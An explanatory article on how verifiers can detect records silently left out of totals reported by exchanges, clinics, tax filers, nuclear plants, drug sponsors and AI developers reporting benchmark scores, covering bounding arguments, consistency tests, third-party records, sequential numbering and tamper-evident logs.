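# Verifying aggregate results reported by intermediaries without access to underlying records

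## What can an intermediary leave out of a total, and why is it hard to see?

An aggregate result is one figure computed from many records, such as a sum, an average or a percentage. People often have to rely on aggregates without seeing the records, because the records are private or their holder treats them as a business secret. Testing such a figure from outside is a problem in accounting, public health, cryptography and the evaluation of AI systems, and it involves much the same parties in each field. An *intermediary* holds the records and reports a total. A *verifier* wants to test the total but cannot read the records. *Contributors* are the people or organisations whose data form the records.

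A cryptocurrency exchange, for example, holds coins for its customers. The customers are the contributors, each account balance is a record, and the total is what the exchange owes them all. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reports that Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io all publish evidence about this total to show that they hold enough to pay everyone back. An exchange that is short of funds has an incentive to make the total look small.

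A clinic whose public funding depends on its number of patients has the opposite incentive, because a higher count brings a larger payment. Here the patients are the contributors and the funding body is the verifier. *Verifiable Aggregate Receipts with Applications to User Engagement Auditing* (Kaklamanis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why nobody should simply trust a self-reported count.

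An AI developer also reports an aggregate when it publishes a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The underlying records are the graded attempts, and there is usually no outside contributor to notice if one is missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. They also found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings another tester would need to repeat the run.

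### Correct and still incomplete

A total can fail on correctness, completeness or both. *Correctness* means that the total follows, by the stated rule, from the records the intermediary used. *Completeness* means that those are all the records the intermediary should have used. An intermediary can add up an incomplete set of records without any arithmetical mistake and still report a false total. *Silent exclusion* is leaving records out without saying so, whether on purpose or by accident.

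Accountants have long distinguished the accuracy of a total from its completeness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, defines completeness in its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, as the claim that the financial statements include all the transactions and accounts that belong in them. Recalculation, in the same standard, checks only mathematical accuracy. An auditor who wants to rely on a company's own data has to test both its accuracy and its completeness, or else test the company's controls over them. The same distinction applies to the cryptographic evidence that exchanges publish, since, as Mohamed and Karame point out, a valid proof of the sum does not show that it includes every customer's current balance.

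Records can go missing from a total for ordinary reasons. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's reported daily Covid-19 totals omitted 15,841 positive cases. Public Health England, the agency responsible, traced the loss to files of test results that had exceeded a maximum size, as UKAuthority reported in *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. The addition was correct, but whole files had not arrived, so the totals on the government's dashboard were too low for a week.

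The same files also failed to reach the contact-tracing system. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15,861 records were missing, nearly two days' worth of cases at the rate England was then reporting. The paper's details also explain why the gap was hard to see from outside. Patients still received their own results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. The loss was not concentrated in any testing site, region or group of people, so a reader comparing regions would probably have found nothing odd.

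Files like these are *batches*, groups of records that an intermediary processes, and can lose or drop, as a unit. A single fault or decision can therefore remove many records at once and leave every remaining batch intact.

### Which way an omission moves the figure

If no record is negative, leaving some out can lower a sum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. An exchange that wants its debts to look small can therefore simply omit some of them, but a clinic that wants more money has to invent visits or count some twice.

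A verifier therefore has to ask what the intermediary stands to gain before choosing a check. Kaklamanis and colleagues designed their system for incentives like the clinic's, and they want it to have "inflation soundness", meaning that the party proving a count cannot overstate it. That guarantee offers little protection against an exchange that understates. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the audited party has no incentive to make its total larger. Besides exchanges, it lists businesses declaring revenue for tax, candidates counting the votes against them, and governments reporting infections during an epidemic. The distinction also matters in auditing, where the relevance of a piece of evidence under the PCAOB standard depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find understatement or overstatement.

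The condition that records are never negative matters because an exchange could otherwise add a fictitious account with a balance of minus one million, which would reduce its stated debts without leaving out any customer. In the audit of Iconomi, a digital-asset platform whose case Chalkias and colleagues describe, the auditor checked for negative balances.

Omission can raise or lower an average or percentage because it changes both the numerator and the denominator. In 2014 the inspector general's office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) identified 1,700 veterans at the department's Phoenix hospital system who needed care but were on no existing waiting list. Their waits did not count in the official figures. For a sample of 226 patients, the hospital's data gave an average wait of 24 days, while the investigators found 115, as UPI (2014) reported. Part of that gap came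 from wrong dates, so it overstates the effect of omission alone, but the investigators named the failure to list veterans properly as a direct cause of the understated waits. Leaving people out made the hospital system look better by lowering its average wait. Omission can also make results look better by raising an average, such as a test score.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 tasks, in 20 batches of 50. The model solves 750 of them, so its true rate is 75%. The final count omits two batches, in which the model solved only 30 of the 100 tasks. The developer therefore reports 720 solved out of 900, or 80%.

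The division is correct, and all 900 results are genuine. But leaving out the two batches lowered the number of solved tasks from 750 to 720 and raised the solve rate by five points, from 75% to 80%. If the missing batches had been easy ones, with 90 of their 100 tasks solved, the developer would have reported 660 out of 900, about 73.3%, and understated its model's performance.

The size of the error depends on two things. Let $m$ be the share of records left out, $p$ the reported rate and $q$ the rate among the missing records. The true rate is

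$$R = (1-m)\,p + m\,q,$$

so the reported rate is too high by $p - R = m(p - q)$. In the example that is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.30), or five points. Dropping two typical batches would barely have moved the score, since $q$ would have been close to $p$. A small omission does a lot of damage only when the missing records are very unlike the rest. Someone choosing what to drop can arrange that, and so can an accident that tends to hit the harder tasks, for instance a time limit that cuts off the longest runs.

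### What a verifier can work out

Suppose the verifier also knows that there were 1,000 tasks. This is the *expected count*, the number of records that should be in the total, and it has to come from somewhere other than the intermediary's final report. The report gives 720 solved out of 900, so 100 tasks are missing. The true rate is therefore between 72% (720 out of 1,000), if the model solved none of the missing tasks, and 82% (820 out of 1,000), if it solved all of them. The actual figure is 75%, but the verifier can't narrow the range without a further assumption.

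The reported 80% could be eight points too high but only two points too low, because a model that scored 80% on the visible tasks could have scored up to 80 points lower on the hidden ones but at most 20 points higher.

This is a simple case of partial identification, the study in econometrics of what incomplete data can establish when they do not determine a single answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the general form. If a share $m$ of the results is missing and the rate among the reported results is $p$, the true rate lies between $(1-m)p$ and $(1-m)p + m$, a range of width $m$. More data with the same share missing would not narrow the range, so a developer that ran a million tasks and dropped a tenth of them would still leave the verifier with a range ten percentage points wide.

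The range depends entirely on knowing how much is missing. The same report, 720 out of 900, is compatible with very different truths:

| Tasks that existed | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 82% |
| 1,800 | 40% | 90% |
| 9,000 | 8% | 98% |

A verifier who doesn't know the expected count cannot tell which row applies, and further rows would widen the range towards 0% and 100%, so the verifier cannot bound the true rate. Knowing the expected count also helps little if the developer publishes only "80%" and leaves out the count of 900. Four solved tasks out of five also make 80%, and with the other 995 of the 1,000 tasks missing, the true rate could be anything from 0.4% to 99.9%.

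Sums are harder to bound from above, because knowing how many values are missing doesn't limit their size. Suppose a verifier learns that an exchange has left out 100 customers. Since no balance is negative, the exchange owes at least what it has stated, but it might owe far more if one of the missing customers has a very large balance. To set an upper limit on the debt, the verifier would need a cap on each balance as well as a count of customers. Manski makes the corresponding point about averages, that the worst-case method yields no information if the missing values have no limits.

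The usual way to avoid wide ranges is to assume that the missing records resemble the ones in hand, which statisticians call "missing at random". In the example, this assumption gives 80% again, which is wrong by five points. Manski considers it rarely credible outside a properly run randomised experiment, and it seems especially hard to justify when an intermediary may have chosen what to leave out.

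Whether a worst-case range is narrow enough to be useful depends on the claim being verified. If the developer needs to show that its model solves at least 70% of the tasks, the floor of 72% is enough, even with batches missing. If the threshold is 78%, the verifier has learned almost nothing. The complaint that such ranges are too wide to be useful is an old one. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a related calculation for surveys in 1954, had come to share it by 1977.

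### Why the missing fact must come from outside

A verifier cannot tell from a total alone whether any records were left out. A developer that had only 900 tasks and one that dropped 100 out of 1,000 can submit the same report, and no calculation on that report will distinguish them. The verifier needs information from another source, such as an expected count. A contributor who knows their own record belongs in the data can also check for it by asking for an *inclusion proof*, which is evidence that a particular record is part of the set.

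Publishing more detail mainly helps outsiders check that a total is correct. In the classical form of an exchange's proof, they cannot recompute what the exchange owes without its internal records. In the design in *LPOR* (2026), the exchange publishes a ledger with a coded identifier and an amount on every line, so anyone can add up the amounts. The ledger would still add up if a customer were left out, so detecting the omission requires someone who knows that the line should be there.

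Proposals for closing this gap often use cryptography and special hardware, and five terms are enough to follow them. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and finding different data that match it is infeasible in practice. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and anyone can check with the matching public key. A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes a set of data without revealing it, so that others can detect a later change. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it.

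All five operate on the data someone supplies. The developer in the example could publish a commitment to its 900 results and a zero-knowledge proof that exactly 720 of them are passes. Both would be valid, and neither would reveal that two batches were missing.

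## Can an omission be detected from published figures and independent totals?

A reader cannot detect missing records from a total alone, but most reports include a little more. A benchmark score, for example, usually comes with the number of tasks, and some scores are arithmetically impossible for some numbers of tasks.

### Checks that need only the report

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 74.9% of a 500-task benchmark in a single pass, where each task counts as either solved or not. Solving 374 tasks would give 74.8%, and solving 375 would give 75.0%. No whole number of tasks gives 74.9%, so something in the report is wrong.

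Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, turned this observation into a general check. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They designed it for psychology, where studies often report the average of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. The mean multiplied by the number of answers must be a whole number, allowing for rounding. In the benchmark example, 74.9% could be rounded from anything between 74.85% and 74.95%, which on 500 tasks means between 374.25 and 374.75 solved, a range that contains no whole number.

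Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported figures the test could check, but 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. The test can't identify the cause of an impossible mean, which might be a typing error, a misstated sample size, or some participants' answers being left out of the average.

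That last possibility makes the test relevant to silent exclusion. If the developer loses a batch of 50 tasks and the model solves 337 of the remaining 450, the score is 74.9%. That score is impossible on 500 tasks, so a reader can detect the omission if it is published beside the benchmark's full size of 500. Detection is partly luck, though, because a run on 450 tasks has 451 possible scores, and to one decimal place only 200 of them are impossible on 500 tasks. The other 251 would pass the test. A developer who knows about the test can also check a score against it before publishing.

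The test gets weaker as the number of tasks grows, because the possible scores lie closer together. With 1,000 tasks or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible. In the earlier example, 800 out of 1,000 would also give the reported 80% (720 out of 900), so the test doesn't detect the omission.

Averaging over several runs has the same effect. If the model solves 374 of the 500 tasks on one run and 375 on the next, its average is exactly 74.9%. Two runs give 1,000 graded attempts, enough to make every one-decimal score possible. (Brown and Heathers's test accounts for the number of questionnaire items for the same reason.) Averaging is good practice because a model's answers vary from run to run, so a verifier has to know the number of runs before calling a score impossible. Partial credit or unequal task weights can also make the check unreliable.

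Digit tests check for a different kind of irregularity. Benford's law describes the leading digits in many collections of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. The leading digit is $d$ with frequency $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented figures tend not to follow this pattern, and auditors sometimes use departures from it to decide where to look.

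Such a test raises many false alarms. Suppose a verifier screens 1,000 sets of accounts, of which 10 are fraudulent, and uses the usual 5% significance level. About 50 honest sets will fail by chance. Even if the test catches all 10 fraudulent sets, only about one in six flagged sets will be fraudulent. The real error rate could be much higher, because plenty of honest data do not follow the law at all, such as benchmark scores that all lie between 60% and 95% and so never begin with 1.

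The digit tests have a more basic weakness in detecting omissions, because they need many individual figures and a verifier may have only a total. Even if an exchange publishes its list of balances but leaves out every tenth customer, the remaining balances are genuine and will have much the same mix of leading digits as the full list. A missing batch would change that mix noticeably only if its digits were unusual and it made up a large part of the data.

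### Comparing two parties' records

Tax authorities have long checked totals without seeing most of the underlying records. They rely mainly on a second party who recorded the same transaction. For instance, an employer reports what it paid an employee, and the authority can compare this with the income the employee declares.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used a tax audit experiment in Denmark to study how much difference third-party reporting makes. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Evasion was generally low, except on the small fraction of income that no third party had reported to the government.

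The audits could find evasion that an ordinary check would miss, so their results are good evidence about where people leave income out. They are weaker evidence about why, because income that only the taxpayer reports may differ from wages in other ways, and so may the people who earn it.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) gets around part of this difficulty by comparing different sales made by the same firm. Under Chile's value-added tax (VAT), a firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its input costs, and it needs receipts from its suppliers to prove those costs. Every sale from one firm to another therefore appears in both firms' books, while a sale to a consumer usually appears only in the seller's, because the consumer has no tax to deduct and no reason to ask for a receipt.

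In December 2008 the Chilean tax authority began sending letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms. The letters told each firm that the authority had selected it for analysis and might audit it if irregularities turned up. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. Over the four months after the mailing, the median VAT payment rose by 7.6% from its earlier level. A placebo letter about new features on the authority's website had no such effect, so the threat of an audit evidently caused the increase.

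The increase came almost entirely from sales to consumers. Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. The effect for sales to other firms was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant.

Pomeranz concludes from this result that firms had been hiding fewer of their sales to other firms than of their retail sales. If they had been hiding both equally, they should have been more worried about their sales to other firms, because an audit uncovers a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a record of it. The experiment doesn't measure hidden sales directly, and firms may have thought the letter was mainly about retail, though Pomeranz saw no sign of that in interviews held before the mailing.

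The authority could see most Chilean firms' purchase records only in an audit, so the comparison seems to have deterred omissions even though the authority seldom carried it out. When it had both sides' figures on file, it calculated the discrepancies and wrote each year to the taxpayers with the largest ones, about 50,000 in all, asking for an explanation or correction.

An independent total can also help detect omissions across a whole country. Chilean officials compared VAT receipts with the central bank's consumption figures and estimated that evasion had ranged between 12% and 27% since 1990. This comparison shows roughly how much is missing, but not which firms left something out.

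### When both sides leave out the same record

Pomeranz distinguishes two ways of hiding a sale between firms. One firm may misreport it alone and hope that nobody compares the books, or both firms may omit it. If both omit it, their books agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the sale.

VAT makes this kind of collusion unattractive in the middle of a supply chain. Suppose a wholesaler sells goods to a shop for 100 pesos, and the shop sells them to consumers for 150. Ignoring its own costs, the wholesaler owes 19 pesos in VAT. The shop owes 28.50 on its sales but deducts the 19, leaving 9.50. If both firms hide the wholesale transaction, the wholesaler saves 19 pesos but the shop loses a deduction of 19, so together they still owe 28.50.

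Collusion becomes profitable once the shop also hides its sales to consumers, because then neither firm owes anything. The shop can hide these sales without anyone's help, and once it does, it no longer needs the wholesaler's receipt. Collusion can therefore start with the shop and spread up the chain to its wholesaler and then to the wholesaler's suppliers.

A second experiment by Pomeranz suggests that enforcement against a firm can also affect what its suppliers declare. The tax authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. Because of delays and a large earthquake, auditors reached only about 27% of the firms. The books of those firms identified 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, compared with suppliers of the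 unwarned firms. Customers showed no significant change. This fits the explanation that a firm expecting an audit insists on receipts, which forces its suppliers to declare their sales.

The experiment also shows that a paper trail is not enough by itself. These firms had always been subject to the same VAT rules, but the records made a difference only once the firms faced the prospect of an audit.

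Agreement between two reports is strong evidence when the two parties would gain from opposite errors. It is much weaker evidence when both would gain from the same omission, and almost no evidence when both figures come from the same faulty source. Comparing England's daily Covid-19 totals with its contact-tracing system in 2020 would not have exposed the missing files, because those files had reached neither. Anyone who compares a cloud provider's records with the computation an AI developer says it used will have to ask the same questions about independence.

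### Estimating a total from partial lists

Sometimes nobody else has the full total, but several people have parts of it. Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, show how to use the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate what is missing from all of them. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from how often they see the same ones again.

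Suppose that various sources mention technology companies 100 times in all. These mentions cover 60 different companies, of which 20 appear only once and 40 appear twice. If $n$ is the number of mentions and $f_1$ the number of companies seen once, the estimated coverage is

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{20}{100} = 0.8.$$

The simplest estimate of the true number of companies is then 60/0.8 = 75, so about 15 are missing. (The full formula adds a correction when some companies are much more likely to be mentioned than others, which comes to zero here.)

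To estimate a missing sum, such as the number of people these companies employ, you also have to guess the size of the missing companies. Large companies are better known and more likely to be on somebody's list, so the average for the known companies is probably too high. Chung and colleagues suggest using the average for companies seen only once, which probably resemble the missing ones more closely. If the 60 known companies have 100 employees each on average, but those seen only once have 40, the estimate for the 15 missing companies falls from 1,500 employees to 600.

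Chung and colleagues tested their methods on answers from paid online workers about employment at US technology companies, and report an almost perfect estimate after 350 answers, but the conditions were favourable. The method needs a fair number of independent sources, and they say it cannot predict extremely rare items. It would therefore miss the omission if an exchange hid its one enormous customer. It would also fail if an intermediary supplied all the lists, because a batch missing from every list would leave the overlap high, wrongly suggesting that the lists were nearly complete.

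### Material balance in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have a version of the problem in which the thing that may go missing is physical. They want to know whether a plant has lost or diverted material that could go into a weapon. Their basic method is to work out how much the plant should have and compare it with what is there. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the calculation as

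$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE.$$

Here $PB$ is the measured stock at the beginning of a period, $X$ is everything added, $Y$ is everything removed, and $PE$ is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock according to the books. MUF, the material unaccounted for, is the amount by which that book stock exceeds the measured stock at the end.

If a plant handles only separate, countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Digital records resemble such items because they can be counted exactly. With powders and liquids, inspectors expect a nonzero MUF even when the operator is honest, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and material sticks to pipes and ends up in waste. To judge whether the figure is unusually large, they compare it with the standard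 deviation of the balance, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$. Proposals to balance an AI developer's declared computation against measurements of its chips must likewise allow for some discrepancy even when the developer is honest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the errors the agency expects for different kinds of plant. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for separate waste storage. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the expected standard deviation is 1%.

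One per cent sounds precise, but a big plant handles a lot of plutonium. Imagine one that starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. The books say that 600 kg should remain, and the inventory finds 570 kg:

$$\text{MUF} = (500 + 8{,}000 - 7{,}900) - 570 = 30 \text{ kg}.$$

The missing 30 kg is nearly four times the roughly 8 kg at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. But the standard deviation is 1% of the 8,000 kg throughput, or 80 kg, so a 30 kg gap is less than half a standard deviation and would be ordinary at a plant where nothing was wrong.

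If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors follow a normal distribution, they should raise the alarm when MUF exceeds about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A theft would have to be about 263 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected, which is enough for more than 30 bombs by the same measure.

Drawing up the balance more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. With monthly balances and the same 1% error on each month's throughput, the standard deviation falls to under 7 kg, and the chance of noticing a sudden loss of 8 kg is about one in three. A patient thief could instead take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which changes each balance very little. Inspectors can look for a slow loss by adding up the monthly figures. Random errors partly cancel when they do this, but errors from a badly calibrated instrument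 don't, because they push every month's figure in the same direction.

Besides the balance, the IAEA uses cameras and tamper-evident seals, which can show that nobody has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents. Inspectors can then avoid a new measurement and its error. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, so inspectors still have to measure the contents to find out.

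Better instruments would not reveal material that never entered the books. If the plant secretly received 50 kg and hid it during the inventory, both $X$ and $PE$ would be 50 kg too low, and MUF would not change. To find that material, inspectors need a record from someone else, such as the sender. They already compare the sender's and receiver's figures for declared shipments. If the sender reports 100 kg for a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the 5 kg counts as a shipper/receiver difference under the IAEA's rules. But if the sender also leaves the shipment out, the two sets of books will match.

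## How can a verifier establish how many records there should be?

The best time to set the expected number of records is before the intermediary knows which ones it would like to drop. A restaurant owner can choose at closing time which sales to hide, and a drug company can choose which trials to publish once it has seen the results. If every sale or trial already has a number, or an entry in a register kept by someone else, a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering or an entry with no matching record.

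### Cash registers that number every sale

Many tax authorities now require such numbering because of software that deletes sales. The OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017), which draws on the experience of 21 tax authorities, describes two kinds. *Phantomware* is a hidden menu in the cash register's own program, and a *zapper* is a separate program or device that the owner connects to the register. Either can delete a sale or reduce its recorded amount. In 2008 Canada's revenue agency charged the owners of four restaurants with zapping nearly 200,000 cash transactions.

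Ordinary receipt numbers don't prevent this, because the software also rearranges the remaining receipts so that they follow in sequence (Boyer and d'Astous 2020, *Tax Compliance and Firm Response to Electronic Sales Recording*). The number therefore has to come from a device that the owner can't reprogram.

In Germany that device is a security module. The federal office for information security (BSI) told parliament that the register opens a new transaction in the module for each sale, and the module gives it the next number in the sequence. The module also sets the start and end times and computes a check value that serves as a digital signature on the record. The ordinance, published by the justice ministry, requires numbers that make gaps recognisable.

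Suppose a restaurant makes 200 sales in a day, numbered 5,001 to 5,200, and the owner deletes twenty of them, 5,100 to 5,119. An inspector who exports the data will see 5,120 straight after 5,099. The owner can't close the gap by renumbering the later sales, because each signature covers the sale's number and only the module holds the signing key. If the owner instead deletes the last twenty sales, 5,181 to 5,200, the gap doesn't appear until the next morning, when the first sale gets the number 5,201.

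A cancelled order does not explain a gap in the numbering either, because the BSI specifies that the number goes up when a transaction starts, and the ordinance requires a record of when each transaction ended or was broken off. The numbering restarts at 0 when the module gets a new signing key, so an inspector also needs to know which keys the module has used and the last number under each. A draft amendment, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Kassensicherungsverordnung* (2025), would add a second sequence that counts the signatures.

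A gap shows how many sales are missing but not how much they were worth, so some devices also keep running totals. According to the OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013), the Swedish control unit contains many counters and updates them with every receipt. If a protected total shows €6,000 for the day and the surviving records add up to €5,300, the missing sales were worth €700.

### What the devices recovered and what they miss

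The most careful estimate of the effect comes from Québec, which put a sales recording module in every restaurant between September 2010 and November 2011. Boyer and d'Astous compared these restaurants with others in eastern Canada, before and after the change. Reported sales rose by 5.7%, or about 37,000 Canadian dollars per restaurant a year. They estimate that the province's restaurants brought in an extra 242 million dollars in tax each year, against a one-time cost of about 37 million for the devices.

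The extra sales hardly raised the restaurants' taxable profits, because their reported expenses rose by almost as much. More than half of the new expenses were wages, and the average restaurant reported about two more employees. Boyer and d'Astous suggest that owners had been using undeclared cash to pay undeclared staff, so the missing sales records had helped to hide missing wage records.

The effect may not last everywhere. The OECD's 2017 report puts the gain in Sweden at about 3 billion kronor a year. But according to ICOHN's *Cash register law crashed* (2024), economists at Jönköping University found that reported turnover rose about 4% in the first months and then fell back to its old level. They suspect that businesses found other ways to hide income, and that a burst of unannounced inspections contributed to the initial rise. Their study controlled for seasonal effects, so it probably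 measures the effect of the registers themselves better than the OECD's figure does.

*The effect of the introduction of online cash registers on reported turnover* (Lovics, Szoke and colleagues) found that after Hungary introduced the registers, small firms' reported turnover rose by 23% in retail and 35.1% in accommodation and food. Large firms pay most of the country's VAT, but *Digitalization against tax evasion* (Tóth, Ván and colleagues, 2025) found that their reported turnover rose less, which limited the gain in revenue.

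The simplest way to evade a certified register is to leave a sale unentered. If a waiter takes cash and never rings up the meal, the module never starts a transaction, and the transaction numbers stay consecutive. The counter establishes only how many sales someone entered, which may be fewer than the meals the restaurant served.

Québec tried to close this gap by requiring restaurants to give every customer a bill from the device, and by encouraging customers to ask for it. Inspectors also made close to 16,000 visits in about two years and issued about 3,800 statements of offence, roughly half of them for failing to give a customer the bill. The device made so many visits practical by cutting the time needed to audit a restaurant from 70 hours to three. Québec has since moved to a cloud system, and Revenu Québec's *Tax Evasion in the Restaurant Sector* gives 31 May 2025 as the deadline for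 restaurants to start sending their transaction data through it. This puts a copy of the data outside the owner's reach, but the copy still includes only the sales that someone enters.

### Registering a study before its results exist

Medical researchers may be tempted to omit a study once they see its results, so a register has to list the study before the results arrive. Companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use them in an application to sell a drug. The FDA then reviews the results whether or not a journal publishes them.

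In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to establish how many trials to expect. They found 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each one.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
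|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals included 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA's files included 74, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The drugs' overall effect looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Omission explains only about half of the gap between 51% and 94%. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, so leaving trials out raised the success rate from 51% to 73%. The 11 articles raised it the rest of the way by highlighting some other result as if it had been the main one, when the main outcome chosen in advance had not reached statistical significance.

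In 2022 Turner, Cipriani and colleagues published a follow-up on four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported transparently in journals and eight were missing or misreported. In the first study, only 3 of 36 had been reported transparently. Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about half as much as before. Rules on public registration had become stricter in the meantime, which may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison of so few trials can't establish the cause.

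Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that its results will be published. The FDA had all 74 of the original trials on file, yet 23 never appeared in a journal. Doctors reading those journals couldn't easily discover the gap, because they would have had to obtain the FDA's reviews and match them with articles one by one. Registration also doesn't stop anyone from switching a trial's main outcome, unless a reader compares the article with the original plan.

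A sponsor might also run a study first and register it only if the result is good. That is difficult with a drug trial, which takes months and involves many patients and doctors, but much easier with an AI evaluation that a developer can run privately overnight.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A register is only as good as its protection against later changes. The FDA has no obvious reason to delete a company's trials, but an intermediary that keeps its own register might want to delete entries. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If $r_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is a hash function, the entry's hash is

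$$h_i = H(i,\; r_i,\; h_{i-1}).$$

Portugal's certified cash registers use a version of this idea. According to the OECD's 2013 report, the signature on each receipt covers its date, number and total, plus the signature on the previous receipt in the series.

Suppose an intermediary logs 1,000 batches and later removes batch 400. Every hash from $h_{400}$ onwards changes, but the intermediary can recompute them all in moments, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. The deletion can be detected only if someone outside has kept the old $h_{1000}$. The intermediary therefore has to publish its latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals, and sign both. This signed statement is a commitment to the whole history, and it fixes the expected count up to that day.

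A dishonest intermediary could still keep two logs, showing a contributor one that includes batch 400 and the verifier one that omits it. Each log would pass every check that one person could make alone, so the contributor and the verifier have to compare the signed statements they received. If both statements cover 1,000 entries but contain different hashes, together they prove that the intermediary signed two different histories, and anyone else can check that proof.

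If the contributor's statement covers 800 entries and the verifier's covers 1,000, their hashes should differ even if both come from the same log. To check, the contributor asks for entries 801 to 1,000 and continues the chain from the $h_{800}$ it already has. If the result matches the verifier's $h_{1000}$, both have seen the same log. Once an intermediary has shown two versions of the log, it has to prevent the two observers from ever comparing hashes, because adding the same new entries to both versions will not make their hashes agree again. The observers therefore need a way to communicate that the intermediary doesn't control.

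The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013 for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, so an observer can check a couple of dozen hashes to confirm that a log of several million entries extends an earlier version.

Certificate Transparency also addresses records that are never logged. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of logging, so a certificate that a fraudster keeps out of the logs is of little use. An intermediary that logs its own batches usually faces no such penalty. If it leaves a batch out from the start, the numbering has no gap and both observers see the same incomplete log.

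### A fingerprint kept by someone who sees the records pass

Sometimes a verifier can see every record as it passes but can't store them all. *Randomized Synopses for Query Assurance on Data Streams*, by Yi, Li and colleagues, gives the example of an internet provider that pays another company to analyse its network traffic. The company might skip some of the work to save money. The provider sees the same traffic but doesn't want to repeat the analysis, which might require a separate total for every pair of addresses.

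The provider could check a single grand total by keeping a running sum. That wouldn't be enough for a report with many groups, because the company could drop records from one group and hide the loss by inflating another. Yi and colleagues designed a *synopsis*, a kind of fingerprint that lets the provider check all the groups at once. It takes three machine words of memory, however many groups there are.

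Number the groups from 1 to $n$, and let $v_i$ be the true count or sum for group $i$. The provider picks a large prime number $p$ and a secret random number $\alpha$ smaller than $p$, and starts with the value 1. Whenever a record adds an amount $u$ to group $i$, the provider multiplies its value by $(\alpha - i)^u$ and keeps only the remainder after dividing by $p$. After all the records have passed, the value is

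$$X(v) = (\alpha-1)^{v_1}(\alpha-2)^{v_2}\cdots(\alpha-n)^{v_n} \bmod p.$$

When the company reports its totals, the provider puts them into the same formula and compares the result with its own value. For example, with three groups of 3, 2 and 1 records, $p = 101$ and $\alpha = 10$, the provider's value is the remainder when $9^3 \times 8^2 \times 7$ is divided by 101, which is 59. If the company drops one record from the second group, its totals give $9^3 \times 8 \times 7$, which leaves a remainder of 20, and the provider knows that something is wrong.

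A false report passes only if the two products agree at $\alpha$. Each product is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $m$, the largest possible grand total. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than $m$ values, so the chance of missing an error is at most $m/p$. In the small example that is 6/101, or about 6%. With a million records and a prime near $2^{61}$, it is less than one in a trillion. The provider has to keep $\alpha$ secret, because a company that knew it could work out false totals with the right remainder.

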